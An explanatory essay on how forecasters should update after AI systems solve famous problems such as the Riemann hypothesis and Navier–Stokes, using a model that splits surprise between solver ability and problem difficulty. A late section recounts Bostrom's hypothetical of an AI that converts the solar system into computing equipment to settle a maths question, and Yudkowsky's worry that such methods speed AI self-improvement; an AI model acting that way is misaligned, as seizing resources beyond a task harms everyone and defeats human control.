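The correction can also make a forecast worse. Moving from 20% to 43% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above the midpoint of the two, about 31%, so the move requires a reason to think the chance is that high. A rising trend in partial results would be a good reason, and so would a credible statement from a laboratory working on the problem. Forecasters' general record of being too slow about AI supports a smaller move.

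Physical tasks need separate treatment even when AI is involved. Mayland was more optimistic than the panel about mathematics but more cautious about self-driving cars. The median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland forecast 2.2%, because companies must build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city. He was adjusting each forecast for the obstacles in that field, though the outcome isn't known yet.

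The timing of a forecast also matters. A forecast made in 2023 predates both Olympiad gold and the Millennium solutions, so it needs a large correction or, better, replacement with a newer forecast. People who answered in November 2026 had already seen those results and may have raised their odds, in which case tripling those odds would count the same results twice.

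## Update when the challenge falls

A surprising success means that the forecaster either underestimated the solver or overestimated the difficulty of the problem. The difference matters for the next forecast, because a stronger solver will probably solve other problems too, whereas solving an easy problem may be little evidence about the rest.

### Dividing the surprise

In a simple model, the solver's ability and the problem's difficulty are numbers on the same scale, and the solver succeeds if its ability is greater than the difficulty. The forecaster knows neither number exactly. The model assumes that the uncertainty about each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the forecaster's errors about the two are independent. A curve's *variance* measures its width, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

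Say ability has a variance of 1, difficulty has a variance of 3, and the forecaster expects ability to fall 2 points short.

1. The gap, ability minus difficulty, has a mean of −2. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the gap has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.
2. Success needs a gap above zero, which is one standard deviation above the mean. That happens 16% of the time.
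3. After a success, the forecaster keeps only the part of the curve above zero. Its mean is −2 + 2 × 0.242/0.159 = 1.05, where 0.242 is the height of the standard normal curve at one standard deviation and 0.159 is the area beyond it. The estimated gap has risen by 3.05.
4. That rise divides in proportion to the variances. Ability had one of the four units, so the estimate of ability goes up by a quarter of 3.05, or 0.76. The estimate of difficulty goes down by the other three-quarters, or 2.29.

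In general,

share of the surprise credited to ability = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of difficulty)

In this example, the forecaster gives "the problem was easier" three times as much credit as "the solver was stronger", only because they were less sure about the problem's difficulty than about the solver's ability. That is often reasonable for a famous conjecture, because nobody knows how long the shortest proof is before someone proves it, while an AI system's results on hundreds of other tasks limit how wrong we can be about its ability. A forecaster who was equally unsure about both should split the credit evenly.

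### Expected failures and surprising successes

If the solver had failed, the estimated gap would have fallen by only 0.58. Estimated ability would have dropped by 0.14 and estimated difficulty would have risen by 0.43. The table repeats the calculation for other starting forecasts, with the same variances.

| Chance of success beforehand | Change in estimated ability after success | Change after failure |
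|---|---|---|
| 84% | +0.14 | −0.76 |
| 50% | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 16% | +0.76 | −0.14 |
| 2.3% | +1.19 | −0.03 |
| 1% | +1.33 | −0.01 |

The bottom row resembles a real forecast. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether this would happen before July 2025. The median of 73 forecasters was 1%. No AI system did it, and anyone who agreed with the 1% should have learned almost nothing from that. They would have learned 99 times as much from a success.

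Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 also failed, as nearly everyone expected. Scientific American reported that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis itself and tried 650 ideas that didn't work before reaching its result about a related question. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann said they all do, and Claude's result raised that figure to 67.2%. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. He may well have been right about them, since the proof that came in November developed from a different argument. But Claude's failure in August was poor evidence about what it would manage by the end of the year.

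### One success or several

One success mostly suggests that the problem was easier than expected. Several successes by the same solver on separate problems are stronger evidence that the solver is more capable than expected. If it solves five, a single underestimate of its ability would explain all five results. Otherwise, the forecaster must have independently overestimated the difficulty of each problem.

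Suppose the solver tries several problems, each with the same 16% chance beforehand and its own independent difficulty, and solves every one.

| Problems solved | Rise in estimated ability | Fall in estimated difficulty, for each problem | Chance of solving the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.29 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.91 | 35% |
| 5 | 2.18 | 1.31 | 54% |

The last column is the one to use in a forecast. A single win raises the chance of success on the next comparable problem from 16% to 26%, which is a real change but much smaller than most people seem to think that day.

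The table doesn't apply if a single trick makes all five problems equally easy. The five wins then count as one, estimated ability rises by 0.76 instead of 2.18, and the chance of solving a problem where the trick doesn't help is still 26%. If several different solvers succeed on the same problem at about the same time, more of their success should be attributed to the problem being easier than estimated, because the problem is what they have in common.

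### Navier–Stokes, 8 September

A run of smaller results preceded the autumn of 2026. Williams dates the run from 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which he calls somewhat famous. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 on 19 July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra.

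Expectations for the Navier–Stokes problem were still mixed in June 2026. *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported that month on new results that challenged AI's promise for fluid equations and suggested "a more human path forward". Less than three months later, OpenAI published its solution, a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds in a fluid under a smooth outside force.

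De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recall in *After Math* that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on the same equations, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". As a comparison of how surprising the two events were, this is a bit generous to forecasters, because Deep Blue won within a few years of the date projected from chess ratings.

How much the announcement on 8 September should have changed a person's forecast depended on what they already knew. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then heard that OpenAI had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. People who knew this in late August would have thought a solution that autumn far more likely than the public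 did, so the announcement should have changed their forecasts less.

Two groups using different AI systems were closing in on the same equations within weeks of each other. By the reasoning above, OpenAI's model deserves somewhat less credit, because the problem had perhaps become ready to be solved. But the efforts may not have been independent. Buckmaster has accused OpenAI of taking up the pair's method after hearing of their work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Both groups also relied on the latest models, so the timing is also consistent with frontier AI in general having become strong enough.

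Mathematicians could not settle the question by reading the solution. Brumfiel (2026) reported two weeks later, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they were not learning much from it. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, with no outside force. The advance is substantial, but it belongs to the same family of problems, so a forecaster should not count it as a fully separate success.

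### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. Williams counts 706 significant results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an article in Quanta Magazine that gives 377, most of them from a single prompt. The counts presumably differ because people group the manuscripts differently and use different standards for what counts as significant.

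On any of these counts, this is much better evidence of ability than the Navier–Stokes solution. So many unrelated problems can't all have been easier than expected by coincidence, and if one prompt was usually enough, skilled human guidance can't explain the successes either.

The number of problems the model failed to solve is missing. Suppose a forecaster expected a 16% success rate, as in the example, and the model solved 700 problems. If it tried 1,000, its success rate was 70%, and the estimate of its ability should rise by about 2.9. If it tried 20,000, the rate was 3.5%, and the estimate should fall by about 1.1, even though the list of solved problems is the same. In *Math 2.0*, a talk from that month, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026) made two compatible claims that a forecaster needs to consider together. He said that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remained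 unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure", and that users increasingly needed no special expertise to get solutions from AI.

One day before OpenAI's release, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, and the APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had long assumed that no method could bring the exponents in the running times below 2 and 3, respectively. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

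Here the problems were literally easier than expected, because the assumptions were claims about how hard the problems are. Finding such methods was still a significant achievement, since people had failed to do so for decades. The result came from a different company's model, so OpenAI's training methods alone can't explain both October results.

### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November

#### What Alpöge and Claude each did

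Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of the work. Alpöge was combining two ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof built on existing proofs of a version of the hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. One of these, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times an expression equals zero at the same point. Multiplicity is easy to detect in polynomials by differentiating them, but nobody knew how to do anything equivalent with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long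 the chain should be, and Alpöge singled this out as the line that would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an idea from OpenAI's release, related to Stepanov's, and ends on 16 November. The November proof and the October results are therefore not separate successes in the table's sense, because one of OpenAI's results supplied a starting point for the proof, which might have taken longer without it. The timeline covers only 41 days, although several accounts describe months of work. They may be counting Alpöge's earlier projects with Claude, from which he evidently learned how to work with it.

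#### The machine check

Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it before.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had done this and got the same output.
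3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proof, had posted the four questions eight days before the announcement, so nobody could have tailored them to this proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, run on the University of Waterloo's computers, which also found no errors.

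#### The forecasts just before

The proof surprised almost everyone, but the forecasts people quote as evidence of this need some care.

| Forecast | Where it comes from | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | Metaculus; Häggström links to the question, and Mowshowitz shows the forecast from just before the announcement | When the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved |
| 2050 | A remark by Tao; Williams links to a video, and Häggström to a post on X | When an AI-assisted proof might come |
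| 10% by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Williams | Whether anyone would solve another Millennium problem |
| 0.05% within 40 days | Claude, in an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted and Mowshowitz describes | Whether someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz points out that many people there don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but much later than 2026.

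Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is easy to confuse with this one because its median in mid-2026 was also December 2035. It is about an AI resolving any Millennium problem on its own and getting the result into a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered, and they gave a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030, so a median of 2035 can still leave a substantial chance of a much earlier date.

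Tao's 2050 is the weakest forecast of the four. Williams describes it as speculation, and a single year doesn't show how likely Tao thought an earlier proof was. In an interview that March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the problem because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody knows how to predict when people or machines will make such an advance.

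The superforecasters did best. They answered after the Navier–Stokes solution in September and had already updated a lot on it. Their 10% was more than ten times the probability that the constant hazard rate from old conjectures implied for the rest of the year.

Judged only by the numbers, Claude did worst. If the yearly chance is constant, a median nine years away implies about a 0.8% chance in any 40-day period, about 17 times Claude's figure. Claude also called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, because people are much more likely to ask whether a proof will appear within weeks if one has just appeared.

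### Was the problem easier than expected?

After the announcement, somebody on X suggested that a problem solved sooner than expected was perhaps easier than expected. In the model above, this is correct and usually the larger part of the explanation, though Häggström, a mathematician, considers most such arguments "cope".

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that it passed all the checks and proves exactly the same theorems. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original 17 million lines, so the problem needs far less argument than the original length suggested. The problem may also be easier than the record of human failure suggests. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt it because they saw it as a waste of time.

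The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepted the point. But he replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, it may be time to worry that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms is "easier than expected" too.

Soares is in effect denying that the errors about difficulty are independent. Perhaps people overestimate how difficult hard problems in general will be for AI, because they judge them by how hard they are for people. Suppose one of the three units of variance in difficulty comes from a shared error like this and the other two are particular to each problem. A success then raises estimated ability by 0.76 as before, but it also lowers the estimated difficulty of *every* similar problem by 0.76. The chance of solving the next one rises from 16% to 39%, rather than to the 26% calculated for independent errors. So "it was easier than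 expected" is reassuring only if the reason was peculiar to the Riemann hypothesis. This calculation doesn't settle whether designing AI algorithms is similar enough to share the error.

#### The problem people named in advance

Yudkowsky argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes at length, that selection explains the Riemann result less well than it explains the earlier ones. After those, one could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis beforehand as a warning sign, more often than any other challenge.

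A solved problem is stronger evidence if you named it in advance. If there are 100 famous problems and each has an independent 2% chance of being solved this year, the chance that at least one is solved is 87%, so a headline about one of them should not surprise you. But if it is the one you named in January, you have seen something that had only a 2% chance of happening.

The claim that people named the Riemann hypothesis holds up reasonably well. Snider thinks the alarm is overdone, but *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) points to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky named it. Häggström quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". The computer scientist Matt Blaze (2026) called it a go-to example of a problem beyond what we are equipped to solve, but put P versus NP in the same class. Memory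 is also unreliable here. Häggström meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, then checked and found that the essay used P versus NP. Nobody seems to have counted, so the claim that people named the Riemann hypothesis "more often than any other" is plausible but not established.

Naming a problem in advance removes the suspicion that someone picked it because AI had already solved it. But it doesn't make estimates of the problem's difficulty more accurate, so forecasters surprised by a solution still have to judge how much of the surprise is due to AI being more capable than they thought and how much to the problem being easier.

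#### The mathematician and the computers

So far "the solver" has meant the model, the person guiding it and the computing power together. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI claims, argues that AI could not have done this alone. He stresses that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who knows AI well and drove the work throughout. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wondered how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill with AI systems and how much reflects better models and more computation. He guessed "surely some of both".

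Marcus's description of the work fits Alpöge's own, but a contribution can be essential without being surprising. The rule for dividing the surprise also applies within the solver, so most of the credit goes to whatever the forecaster was least sure about. Brilliant number theorists had been available for more than 150 years, and people were fairly sure what they could do unaided. People misjudged what one of them could do with the newest Claude. The update should therefore be mostly about the model and what a number theorist can do with it, even if Alpöge was indispensable.

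His part matters more for forecasting what comes next. If each such proof needs someone with his knowledge of number theory and AI, there will be only as many proofs as a handful of people can guide. If one prompt is enough, as it reportedly was for most of the October results, the main limits will be computing power and the supply of problems.

Computing power can also explain part of a surprise. Suppose the forecaster learns afterwards that the developers spent far more on computing power than anyone had assumed, enough to add a full point to the solver's effective ability. The expected shortfall should then have been 1 point instead of 2, and the chance of success 31% instead of 16%. The update about the model itself shrinks from 0.76 to 0.57. If computation keeps getting cheaper, others will soon be able to afford the same effort.

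### The jump in the odds on P versus NP

The sharpest reaction was in a prediction market on the exchange Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the writer Patrick McKenzie noticed that the price for somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz, who quotes McKenzie, called this an overreaction.

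Going from 5% to 50% means going from odds of 1 to 19 to even odds, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19.

The ability and difficulty model gives a rough idea of what that requires. Suppose both problems had a 5% chance of being solved beforehand. The result depends on how much of the uncertainty is common to both problems, which includes uncertainty about the solver's ability and any shared error in judging their difficulty.

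| Share of the uncertainty in common | Chance for P versus NP after the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 49% |

The Riemann proof alone could justify the new price only if about four-fifths of the uncertainty about P versus NP had the same source as the uncertainty about the Riemann hypothesis. That share seems too high. The Riemann proof could adapt an argument that already worked for function fields. P versus NP has no comparable solved version, and complexity theorists have proved that several standard types of argument can't settle it. The 3SUM and shortest-path results are closer in subject, but they are faster methods, whereas a proof that P and NP differ must rule out every fast method for certain problems.

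The old price was probably wrong as well. Mowshowitz thinks it should already have been above 5%, which is hard to dispute after the news of September and October. If so, part of the jump came from traders in a neglected market catching up with those two months of news. Some traders may also have acted on rumours. McKenzie stayed out partly because he had no better "whisper network" than other buyers. When private information moves a price, the price can be right for reasons outsiders can't reconstruct.

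The prices for different dates weren't very consistent with each other, though. On 25 November the market gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution in the 37 days left in the year. If the chance per day were constant, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 would imply only about 6% for those 37 days, and 16% for those days would imply 85% by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low, and had no strong view on the price for 2028.

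A rise to between 12% and 24% would have been easy to defend, and a trader who thought the starting price was stale could have defended a somewhat larger one. A price above 50% would have required information that the Riemann proof didn't supply. EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) noted on 27 November that P versus NP remained unresolved, but this isn't evidence against the traders, since even they expected it to stay open that week.

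### What to check in the first days

A forecaster can usually answer some of these questions within a week of hearing that a challenge has fallen, and each answer changes how much to update.

1. **Has anyone independent verified it?** Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge's claim came with code that others could check within a day. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, which became public the same day, had no such check, and Torres reports that within hours readers using AI models had found problems in it. Acceptance of the proof is what counts here, whatever happens to the prize.
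2. **How many attempts failed?** This covers other problems as well as earlier tries at the same one. We know about Claude's failure in August because it led to a publishable result on the way. Anthropic called that result an unintended byproduct, and an attempt that produced nothing might never have become public.
3. **What did people contribute?** Look for who chose the approach, who noticed the dead ends and how many prompts it took. There is a wide range even within one company. When Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August, Anthropic staff wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, but that was a theorem people had already proved.
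4. **What did it cost?** Compare the computation with what you assumed when you made your forecast. For Navier–Stokes, the estimate of at least $10 million was far beyond what most research groups could spend on one problem.
5. **Do similar problems follow?** This takes longer, but it is the best test of whether the solver or the problem deserves the credit. Close relatives don't count for much. Alpöge's method also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and he expects it to reach an extended version, but these successes share one method. Results of similar weight in distant fields would count for far more. Calegari expects many of them if AI progresses over the next year as it did over the last. If the next year brings only relatives of problems that AI has already solved, forecasters should move some of the credit back from the solver to the problems.

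## Judge how far one result carries to other abilities

A mathematician may only want to know which conjecture AI will prove next, but most people who hear that a famous challenge has been met, or remains unmet, want to know how close AI in general is to human ability. To infer that from the result, they have to assume, often without saying so, that only a system with broad ability could meet the challenge.

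If that claim were certain, one success would settle the matter. Since it never is, a forecaster should ask how much more likely the success is if broad ability is near than if only narrow methods have improved. A forecaster might give a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will match experts in most intellectual work within three years. If a challenge had an 80% chance of falling this year if that forecast is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and a success would double the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the chances were 90% and 80%, the ratio would be 1.125 and the forecast would rise only to 22%.

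People tend to underestimate the second probability in each pair, because it should account for ways to pass the test that nobody has thought of yet. The Winograd Schema Challenge is an unusually well-documented example.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" obviously means the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase instead. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing AI on pairs of sentences like these. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example.

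The designers used pairs to block shortcuts. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the noun mentioned last" is right only half the time on average. The designers also rejected pairs that a test-taker could solve by word association. For example, they ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant.

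Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), called their test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help much. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of the test's questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense we reserve for people. They preferred to defend a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They expected a successful system to need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, and thought the most promising approach was to write this knowledge down in a formal language, though they would accept using statistics from large amounts of text if that worked better.

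#### The contest and the forecast

The only contest took place in July 2016, sponsored by the speech technology company Nuance. Under the *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules*, the first team to score 90% in both rounds would win $25,000. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems. The best got 29 of the 60 first-round questions right, or 48%. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected one team's systems, and with corrected files two of them scored 58%. People had scored above 90%. No team qualified for the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas, so the organisers never held it. Nuance later withdrew, and the prize is no longer offered, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the organisation that promoted the contest.

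Not long afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky was in the audience when a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he recalls asking them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other was "quite confident" that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%, whatever techniques people used.

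Kocijan, Davis and colleagues collected the later scores in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The table shows some results on the standard set of 273 questions.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | A small language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training for the task | 70.7% |
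| May 2019 | A language model with extra training on similar questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A language model with extra training on thousands of similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training for the task | 88.3% |

(People scored 92% on about half of these questions in one study, and 86.5% on all of them in another.)

The panellist was right. When Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in 2017, it had about a year left, and a result of up to 70% had already appeared. Kocijan and colleagues list a 70% result from 2017, perhaps the same one, but it used a modified version of the questions. On the full set, the best score in their table for 2018 is 63.7%. The 90.1% came about a year after the forecast period ended. Someone who took the forecast to mean that AI was far from having common sense would soon afterwards have had to decide whether AI now had it.

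#### What the defeat showed

Several people had warned that solving the Winograd Schema Challenge wouldn't show that a machine had common sense. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without understanding anything. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that came fairly close to human scores.

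Kocijan's co-authors include two of the challenge's creators, Davis and Morgenstern. They concluded that the questions were easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but that the challenge failed in its third aim, which was to be an adequate test of common sense. This was partly because of the questions themselves. Other researchers found that simple word patterns gave away the answers to 37 of the 273. For example, in a question about a tree crashing through a roof, the word "repaired" is more closely associated with roofs than with trees. Scores also dropped significantly in experiments that corrected for lax marking, leftover clues and leaks from training data.

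The designers' larger mistake was to assume that a machine would have to solve the problem as people do, by using common sense to work out what "it" refers to. Kocijan and colleagues also criticise the narrow coverage. Good schemas were so hard to write that Davis managed only about three an hour, and the collection hardly touches on ethics, crafts or what people believe about one another's beliefs.

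Their verdict fits the 90.1% result well, because that system was trained on a large set of similar questions. It fits GPT-3 less well, because GPT-3 learned to predict text in general and nobody trained it specially for pronouns. A system like that should be rare if only narrow methods are improving. The same approach led to ChatGPT two years later, so anyone who dismissed both results as tricks missed a sign of broader progress. Kocijan and colleagues found little evidence of consistent common sense in the language models of 2022, and newer models need a fresh assessment. But they were right that a score on these questions couldn't establish whether a model has it.

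### Chess and the cheap routes

Chess had raised similar hopes. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter, who was right about Winograd schemas, wrongly speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with the game. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had no other notable abilities.

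Yudkowsky thinks Deep Blue mostly showed that chess can be played surprisingly well without techniques that carry over to other tasks, and showed much less about progress towards AGI. He considers this typical of early successes, because we are unsure how much thought each impressive task requires and how easily shortcuts can replace it, so the first tasks AI manages tend to be the ones we were most wrong about.

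To see how strong this effect can be, suppose experts list 20 tasks that they believe require broad ability, but each task has a 5% chance of having a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The chance that at least one task has a shortcut is 64%. The experts should therefore expect AI to solve one of the 20 tasks eventually, even if it makes no progress towards broad ability. If they had picked a single task beforehand, the chance of being misled would have been only 5%.

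The method gives some indication of whether a success relied on shortcuts specific to the task. Deep Blue relied on special chess hardware and hand-tuned chess knowledge. Yudkowsky judged AlphaGo differently, because it applied fairly general learning techniques to Go. He took its victory mainly as evidence that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected. That was a reasonable conclusion given what was known in 2017.

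Concentrated effort can also produce a success that doesn't carry over. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding ways to break into software, as a step forward, but points out that people rarely devote serious resources to looking for them. Part of the model's success may therefore come from the money, talent and computation Anthropic applied to a neglected problem. The same effort might solve other neglected problems, but we can't assume the model would do as well on problems where experts have already worked hard.

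### When is it fair to change the test?

AI enthusiasts have long complained that people stop calling something intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Yudkowsky replies that the enthusiasts overlook how often the task turned out to have a shortcut. Both sides have a point. Critics who drop every test once AI passes it will never have to change their minds, but some tests are bad, and critics who never drop those will be misled.

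The standard has also moved in AI's favour. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the term AGI became popular among researchers who were frustrated by projects like Deep Blue and wanted to return to the goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. According to Mitchell, common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean the mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. That may be a sensible thing to forecast, but achieving it shouldn't count as success for a prediction that used the original meaning.

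A revision is fair if it meets four conditions:

1. It names a specific way to pass the test without the ability.
2. The same objection would count against a test that AI had failed, or a person had passed.
3. The critic says what would count as success on the new test before anyone attempts it.
4. The critic still makes whatever update the old result deserved.

The best evidence that an objection to a test is made in good faith is that it was raised before the result. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should have to explain their answers to Winograd schemas, because a program might otherwise get them right without any common sense. When researchers later built tests that required explanations, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation. The proposal was therefore fair, though the organisers had reason to reject it at the time because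 they had no clear way to mark explanations.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, and they say the AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis don't meet that definition. This concern wasn't invented to deny AI the credit, since mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. The definition is defensible as a view of what mathematics is for. But the result should still change our estimate of what AI can do, because people had predicted that AI would be unable to establish that the hypothesis is true, and it did.

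### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Before the proof, some people had said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be dangerous. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a coffee break at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, when the reporter asked mathematicians whether they really didn't care if a person or an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland replied that if an AI proved it, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". The reporter had named the hypothesis only because it was an open question they had heard of.

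It was a quip, and Sutherland gave no argument for it in the article, but one can be pieced together from other mathematicians quoted there. James Maynard took the lack of any clear route as a hint that a proof would require a lot of new mathematics. An AI able to invent that much would have to be very creative, and so might well be formidable in other fields too.

Williams and others also mention Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing equipment. The AI in this example is already superintelligent, and Bostrom uses it to show what such a system might do to complete a harmless-looking task. The example is sometimes counted as an early warning about a proof, but it gives no reason to think that only a dangerous system could find one.

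Yudkowsky's argument, which Mowshowitz quotes, is narrower than Sutherland's remark. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is well short of weapons grade, but the same production line might reach it. Häggström agrees because he thinks AI research has much in common with mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, the three fields in which AI improved enormously in the preceding year.

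Alternatively, the skill may not extend far beyond such fields. A computer can check a proof, so developers can have a model try millions of times and reward it when it succeeds. Nobody can do the same with wedding plans. The proof should therefore change a forecaster's estimates for the two hypotheses by very different amounts, even if both began at 20%.

| Hypothesis | Chance of the proof if true | Chance if false | Forecast after the proof |
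|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be excellent at anything a computer can check | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| AI will soon match experts in most intellectual work | 30% | 20% | 27% |

The percentages are made up, and the 20% in the second row is based on the assumption that the alternative is an AI that is excellent only at what computers can check. The figure would be lower for someone who thinks mathematical creativity carries over widely and higher for someone who sees the proof as mostly a search. AI research falls somewhere between the two hypotheses. A computer can quickly measure whether a change makes a small model better at predicting text, but finding out whether a new idea is worth months of work on a large model takes longer and costs far more.

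#### What AI could do elsewhere in late 2026

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the idea that AI is strongest where success is easy to check. Tom Adamczewski said on the Epoch AI podcast that systems did so well on MirrorCode, where they rebuild an existing program, because the task specifies exactly what the program must print for every input. An AI can therefore tell how far it has got and keep working for a very long time. One of the programs AI rebuilt had about 16,000 lines of code in its original version.

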